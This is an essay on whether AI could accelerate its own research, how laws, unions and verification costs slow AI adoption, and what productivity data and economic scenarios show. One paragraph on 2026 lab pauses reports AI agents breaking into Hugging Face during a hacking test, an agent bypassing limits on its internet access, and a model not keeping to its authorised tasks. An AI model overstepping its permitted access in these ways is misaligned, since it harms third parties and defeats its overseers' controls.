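Some research tasks may be hard to automate, and they could slow down everything else. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". If a ten-month project includes one month of work that only people can do, AI that finishes the rest instantly makes the project ten times as fast. Making the AI better at its own part would not speed up the project any further.

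The limit is less strict if extra work on automated tasks can make up for less work on human ones. A team might run many cheap experiments, for example, instead of thinking hard about which one to choose. In Tadepalli's model, the greatest possible increase in research output is:

maximum increase = (1 − α)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

Here α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) measures how easily one kind of task can replace another. If σ is 0, the project needs every task in fixed proportions, and automating 90% of tasks allows at most a tenfold increase. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. That σ comes from a model of AI's effects on the whole economy, so it may not describe AI research well.

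Earlier models usually started from the point at which AI could do all the research. Tadepalli's model allows an explosion even if humans always have to do a few of the tasks, as long as *capability* and *efficiency* both improve fast enough. Capability progress lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, while efficiency progress gets more work out of each chip on tasks AI can already do. The human tasks become the bottleneck if only efficiency improves, and a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more tasks if only capability does. For example, 1,000 AI researchers can put 20 on each of 50 tasks, but only ten on each of 100.

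Tadepalli measured AI capability using tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For each AI system, METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system completes half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Just under half of the growth in task length came from better software, and only that part counts towards a software explosion.

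Each kind of progress has its own r, and both must exceed 1. The central estimate of r is 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws produced an explosion. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

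The more robust result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this growth differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could greatly change the conclusion.

The capability estimate may be too optimistic, because METR's tasks have clear goals and people could finish them in timed tests. Researchers spend much of their time choosing problems or working out why a result looks wrong, and AI may not improve at this work as quickly. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

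Other models have the opposite problem of leaving out much of what smarter AI could add, because in them enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Chan and colleagues think this omission could make existing estimates of r too low.

### Training time and the limits of software

Even an AI workforce that needed no human help would have to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more. In the table above, the tenth doubling takes 18 days when r is 1.6. A company could not achieve that by training a new model from scratch each time.

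Ord argues that most models of the software loop leave out this delay, which he calls the *generation time*. In those models, improvement is continuous, so a better system starts to help with research as soon as anyone has the idea for it. If each generation takes a fixed three months, growth can still be extremely fast. A system that improves twofold in its first generation, then fourfold, 16-fold and 256-fold, is more than 30,000 times as good after a year. But because it improves in separate steps, it could become infinitely good by a particular date only if the time between generations shrank rapidly towards zero.

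A limit on generation time therefore rules out a literal singularity, but progress could still accelerate enough to be dangerous or very useful. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it, and more efficient methods can shorten each training run. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has direct evidence of how much these methods could achieve.

AI may also help with only some parts of its own design. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*. If two stages of training each use 50 units of computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total use falls from 100 units to 55. However much that stage improves, the total can't fall below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some stages also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast.

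The ceiling for AI software as a whole may be much higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that language models need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings of efficiency, and computers might learn even more efficiently than brains. The number of doublings is very uncertain because the comparison relies on rough estimates of the brain's computation and guesses about future models. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone can find methods to achieve those gains.

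In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect any such acceleration to level off eventually, giving an S-shaped curve. They say nobody knows when. The timing matters more than whether the formula contains an infinity, because an acceleration that lasted for two doublings would be a modest surprise, while one that lasted for 17 could transform what AI can do.

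### Whether the loop is already strong enough

AI already does a large share of the work in some laboratories. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic divided the work into 378 types of task, weighted them by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated each. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks remain.

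These shares do not measure the pace of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, all of it would take 74% as long, so research would be about 35% faster. AI also helps people with the remaining work, which could make the gain larger. But people have to check what AI produces, and finishing easy tasks faster may not shorten a project that is waiting for an experiment.

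Direct estimates of the gain vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, which gives a figure of about four times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress because AI can easily write more code than a problem needs. Chan and colleagues add that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

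Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop could sustain an acceleration if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing. Their condition has three parts:

returns to research × gain in research per point of AI capability × points of capability gained from better software > 1

They measure capability with an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, builds from many tests. They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to triple each year. The third part is about 6.5. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the loop is roughly 60% as strong as it needs to be.

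A loop of that strength would still turn a 1% gain in software efficiency from human effort into a total gain of about 2.5%. The better AI would do enough research to add another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, with each round smaller than the last. If the gain per point of capability keeps rising, as Cunningham and colleagues think it has recently, the loop could pass the threshold.

The conclusion is very sensitive to its inputs. One cited estimate puts growth in software efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But the threshold would be higher if total research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, because each unit of effort would then yield less. Data from OpenAI suggest that it may be. The company said in July 2026 that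 the share of its research computing power that staff used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask AI companies to publish more data, especially on how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Outsiders now mostly have to guess at this split.

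### A century of progress in a decade

AI could also speed up research in other fields, even if its own improvement did not accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while AI's total research effort has been growing at least 25-fold a year. Once the two are equal, AI would account for nearly all further growth in research.

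They use the idea production function to calculate how much research it would take to make progress ten times as fast. For the whole economy they set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, so r is only about 0.3. Research effort would immediately have to rise about 21.5-fold. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, effort would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace. After ten years it would be about 600 times its original level.

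Their cautious scenario far exceeds this. After AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold a year for a decade, to about 10 million times its starting level. Technology then improves about 50-fold, as much as it would in more than 300 years at the usual pace. This scenario includes no software feedback loop. With an r of 0.3, technology could not sustain such an acceleration by itself, so the acceleration depends on AI research effort continuing to multiply for other reasons.

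The calculation uses a formula based on research effort that grew by about 4% a year, but applies it to effort that grows by 400% a year. When effort grows that fast, extra researchers may soon have nothing useful to do until the next experiment finishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative formula in which each extra researcher adds much less. Under that formula, ten million times the research effort raises technology growth to about 20% a year, only slightly more than is needed to fit a century of progress into a decade. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find would reduce that growth further.

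They reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some laboratory work with simulations. They also point out that the average pace depends on all fields, so very rapid progress in mathematics and computing could make up for slow progress in medicine. In economic growth, however, each industry counts roughly in proportion to its share of output, as cotton did in Britain. If industries with 20% of output progressed 20 times as fast and the rest kept their current pace, the average would be 4.8 times as fast. For the average to become ten times as fast, AI would also have to speed up industries that depend on drug trials, new equipment and official approval.

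## How institutions speed or slow the spread of AI

Institutions can slow the use of AI without slowing its development. A hospital may have to wait for official approval before it can use a new AI system, but the company that built the system can usually start using it at once, including to design a better one. A shortage of electricity, however, could slow both research and everyday use.

### Research inside AI companies

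An AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. No guild or craft union controls the work, and many of the engineers own shares in the company, so they may gain even if AI takes over their tasks. The closest precedent is Henry Maudslay's workshop, where he could use each improved lathe to build the next without asking anyone's permission. Governments are the main outsiders who could block the research. But a ban in one country would leave companies elsewhere free to continue, just as the emperor's ban on the ribbon loom did not apply in Basel.

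AI companies imposed most of the interruptions of 2026 themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

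These pauses were deliberate caution, not institutional inertia. OpenAI named a danger and said it would resume training once it was confident in its new safeguards, whereas people who benefit from inertia want the obstacle to stay. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, since workers who want to keep out a machine may also call it dangerous. One test is whether the objectors drop their objection when someone fixes the fault.

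A single pause delays progress without changing its later speed. Repeated pauses could do more, especially if AI research is accelerating. If the returns to research effort (r) are 1.6 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months, a two-week pause makes that doubling 8% longer. The tenth doubling would take 18 days without a pause, so a two-week pause makes it 78% longer. If companies paused for the same length of time to check each new generation, they would slow the later stages of an intelligence explosion far more than the early ones.

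### Chips, power and data centres

To build a data centre, a company needs land, planning permission, a connection to the electricity grid and chips from factories that take years to build. Local authorities, utilities and neighbours who go to court can all delay the project. The 2026 pause in Texas data-centre approvals is an example. Unless other states did the same, it was closer to a delay than a blockage, because companies could build elsewhere.

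Such a pause is caution if officials need time to check that the grid can carry the extra load, but it is closer to a guild's ban if established customers only want to keep cheap power for themselves. American factories that wanted electricity before the First World War faced a similar delay, which eased partly because state regulators took over from individual towns.

Even a short delay can matter because computing power is growing so fast. If a company's computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, as the supply of AI chips does, and all its new data centres open six months late, it will have about 45% less at any given time than it would otherwise have. Its growth rate will be the same. Slow approvals may therefore affect which company or country leads more than they affect the pace of the whole field. They would do more harm to research if experiments need ever more chips.

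### Rules that reserve work for people

Institutions have the most power over AI when other businesses start to use it. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart 2026) describes five ways American rules reserve a role for people. The last column of the table covers how much a business could still save by using AI without breaking the rule.

| What the rule fixes | Example | What AI could still save |
|---|---|---|
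| Who may do the work | Drone operators in North Carolina can't sell certain maps without a surveyor's licence | Little, unless a licensed surveyor uses the AI |
| How many people must be present | An American freight train needs two crew members | None of the crew's wages |
| Who decides | A doctor must make the final diagnosis | Time spent collecting and summarising evidence |
| Who controls the machine | An airliner needs a pilot and a co-pilot | Some effort, but no staff |
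| Who bears responsibility | Company officers must certify official filings | Most of the preparation, but not the checking |

Some of these rules limit the gains from automation much more than others. Seven American states have recently passed laws that require a person to take part in decisions about insurance coverage or payment. Suppose an insurance claim takes 50 minutes to read and 10 minutes to decide. If AI does the reading, one employee can handle six times as many claims and still obey the law. But a railway that automates its trains saves nothing on wages as long as it must keep two people on board, although some European countries already allow a crew of one.

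California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions requires a manager to take part, but employers can still use AI to gather the evidence. Firing people takes up only a small part of most managers' time, so the law should have little effect on productivity. It might make employees more willing to work with AI, much as the good-faith rule on dismissals seems to have encouraged invention.

Occupational licences are the nearest modern equivalent of guild rules. Around a fifth of American jobs require some formal certificate, according to Rinehart. Even a very capable AI system can't apply for a licence, so these rules block it from doing the work on its own. But a licensed lawyer or engineer can use AI to serve more clients, whereas a weaver couldn't use a loom that was forbidden. Licensing therefore limits the gains from AI most where the profession also restricts how many people can join or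 how members may work.

Competition can weaken such rules if customers can buy from a place without them. An online company may be able to move to another state, but a grocer has to stay near its shoppers. Rhode Island requires stores with large numbers of self-checkout machines to have one staffed checkout for every three machines, and most shoppers there can't practically buy their groceries in the next state. The rule on train crews covers the whole country, as the English ban on the gig mill did.

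### Automation on the docks

Union contracts can also block automation until they expire. The contract for container ports on the American East and Gulf coasts runs until September 2030 and bans fully automated terminals. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment, but they have to negotiate over staffing. Because one union represents dockworkers at ports from Maine to Texas, a shipping company can't avoid the ban by switching between these ports.

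Some cargo could go through the West Coast, where a different union agreed in 2008 that employers had the right to automate. Some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated much of their work. The West Coast union had made a similar bargain in 1960, when it let employers mechanise in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and protected wages. Workers who lost out to new machines in eighteenth-century Britain rarely received this kind of compensation.

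The two coasts are evidence that a strong union can either block a technique or accept it in exchange for compensation. This evidence applies less to office work. Dockworkers can stop a port by refusing to work, and a ship can't easily unload anywhere else. Most people whose jobs involve writing, analysis or programming have no union, and their employers can buy AI subscriptions without asking them.

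### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI would spread slowly even without rules written to stop it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity and the internet, general-purpose technologies that also spread slowly. They think AI will change the economy profoundly, but expect its main effects to take decades.

"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the spread of AI into four steps. Researchers develop a new capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In a talk of the same name, Narayanan illustrates the early steps with programming. Language models came first, then companies built code editors on them, and then individuals used the editors to make simple apps. The last step is the least predictable because it often requires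 many people to change together. For example, American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their follow-up, adds that AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. Earlier software has already made many of the easy savings in an office, and further savings may depend on a regulator or a court. In law and science, faster work can also set off an arms race. If two opposing lawyers each use AI to write five times as many pages, the judge has more to read and neither client is better off.

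Their critics, including Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, think AI is spreading much faster than this account suggests. Unlike a factory that switched to electric motors, a company that wants to use AI already has most of the equipment, and its supplier can improve the product overnight. Some historical evidence supports them. Kishtainy notes that computing raised productivity much faster than steam had, and that AI might be faster still.

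Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has removed one cause of delay, but think AI spreads only slightly faster as a result. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then took roughly another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In a survey of American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they are weak evidence of how fast AI agents that can finish a long task alone will spread.

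The research stage is a more serious problem for their argument, because AI can improve AI without waiting for doctors or judges to change their habits. They answer that better software can't remove obstacles outside the software, such as laws, experiments and customers' routines. That is a good reason to doubt a sudden economic boom, but a weaker one to doubt rapid improvement in AI itself. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly redesigns AI.

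### How many firms use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share of all American firms with employees that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the official figures. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by late 2029. Electric motors took about 20 years to go from 5% to 53% of American factory power. But this comparison overstates how fast AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question.

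Earlier Census figures on AI use are not comparable with later ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, explains that until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, then broadened the question to any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share that used AI was about 12% under the old wording, 30% by February 2026 under the new one, and 41% by October. Only the rise from 30% to 41% shows faster adoption. Since late October, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. In the second survey with that wording, 25.0% of all firms reported using it.

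Regulation doesn't seem to have kept AI out of health care, one of the most heavily licensed sectors. In early October, 27.6% of health and social care businesses reported using AI, slightly more than the national figure. They may use it mainly for notes and billing, which need no licence. If so, regulation affects what firms do with AI more than whether they use it.

Other surveys find many more users but mostly light use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

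Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had been through its training programme for small businesses. It found that 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully built it into their main operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Business owners who seek out such a programme are probably keener on new methods than most, so AI adoption is likely lower at a typical small business.

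### Frey's verification tax

Programmers adopted AI early, and their work shows how a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches customers. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads showed no matching increase. People still have to test programs and decide what to release, and customers have limited time for new software. The extra code may also have improved existing products in ways that downloads don't measure.

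In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) expects the same problem across office work. He argues that earlier computers mostly sped up calculation and the search for information. A spreadsheet may contain wrong figures, but it does the arithmetic correctly. AI can produce a convincing document that contains invented facts, so an expert has to check it. Frey calls this extra work the *verification tax*.

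Suppose a lawyer takes five hours to write a contract. If AI writes it in a few minutes and she needs two hours to check it, she saves almost three hours. If the contract is so unusual that checking takes six hours, writing it herself would have been faster. Frey gives the real example of Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American law firm that filed an emergency court motion with citations AI had invented. The opposing lawyers found the errors before the firm did.

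He cites two experiments in support. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, mostly by helping beginners with standard questions whose answers were easy to judge. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers working on software they knew well took about 19% longer when they could use AI. They spent much of the extra time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the results. But the trial used tools from early 2025, and engineers who use newer tools generally report large gains, so it is poor evidence about programming today.

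The verification tax could fall as AI makes fewer mistakes. A firm can check one document in ten if errors are rare and cheap to fix, and computers can test much of a programmer's work. But a hospital or bank may still have to check everything because a single error could be so expensive. Frey thinks large gains will require better records of what AI systems did and clear standards for how carefully people must check their work. He expects courts, insurers and regulators to develop these much more slowly than companies release new models.

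This delay differs from one caused by a guild's ban, since even a firm with no rules or unions would want to know whether a contract was correct. It resembles the long search for good factory layouts after electrification. Frey also warns that the problem could get worse. If firms hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts because AI can write first drafts, they will eventually have fewer experts who can check those drafts.

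### What the productivity figures show

Frey wrote in May 2026 that AI had yet to raise American productivity. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. But the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco has a productivity measure that removes the effect of using people and machines more intensively, and it rose by only 0.2% over the year.

The official figures have since improved. Output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives annualised growth of 3.6% for that quarter alone, with output rising at a 3.7% rate and hours worked at 0.1%. But figures for single quarters are unreliable. The bureau had just revised its second-quarter estimate from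 1.4% to 2.1%, and in March 2026 it put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2%.

Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 but slower than the 2.8% a year during the computer boom between 1995 and 2004. Nearly half of the period since 2019 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI can't explain all of the increase in growth. Manufacturing productivity grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the latest quarter.

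AI's contribution to productivity growth could rise even if it stays well short of a boom. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. If every firm achieved that on top of 2.2% growth, productivity would grow almost as fast as it did in the computer boom. These forecasts are weak evidence because most of the executives had not yet seen any gain, but they are much closer to Frey's view than to a singularity.

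### Clark's $44 trillion economy

Jack Clark said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in October 2026 that one economic scenario had American output reaching about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable (2026) puts current output at $30.77 trillion, so this would take growth of a little over 9% a year for four years. In an earlier interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he had predicted growth of 3% to 5% because rapid change would be difficult in the physical world.

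The figure comes from Anthropic's extreme scenario. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does not assign a probability to that scenario. According to Financial Express, Clark said output could reach $44 trillion if AI spread through the economy in the coming year. His claim therefore depends on fast adoption, which Frey, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

The table gives the results for 2030 from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, at 2025 prices. The last column is output multiplied by labour's share.

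| Scenario | Output | Gain over no AI | Labour's share | Labour income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 59.4% | $20.3 trillion |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 56.1% | $20.4 trillion |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 45.2% | $20.1 trillion |

In the modest scenario, people use AI for 4% of the economy's tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's *cognitive work*, meaning work in management, professional, sales and office jobs. Nearly all the extra growth comes from AI doing this existing work. Faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in every scenario, because Korinek and colleagues assume that research still depends on physical tasks. They think this probably understates the effect, since they leave out some of the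 ways AI could speed up its own development.

Rules that reserve tasks for people could reduce the gains from AI more than proportionally. Korinek and colleagues assume that one kind of task can't easily replace another, so the tasks left to people limit total output. In a simplified economy, AI does some tasks at no cost and everyone it displaces moves at once to the remaining ones. With the model's value for how easily tasks replace one another, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − a)², where *a* is the share of tasks that AI does. If AI does 40% of tasks, output rises by 178%. If laws or contracts reserve half of those tasks for people, AI does only 20% and output rises by 56%, less than a third as much.

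Current growth of around 2% doesn't rule out the extreme scenario, because the three scenarios hardly differ before 2028. Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading. Some of the economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show.

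The model also leaves out policy responses, which could be strong in the extreme scenario. Total labour income is hardly any higher than it would be without AI, so almost all the gain goes to owners of capital. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and nearly one in five is unemployed, while pay in other jobs is 34% higher. Parliament could send troops against the Luddites partly because few of them could vote. Cognitive workers make up about 62% of the American workforce, and many already belong to professions that help write their own rules. Unless they received some of the gains, as Sweden's displaced workers did through paid retraining, they would have the motive and the votes to reserve more work for people.
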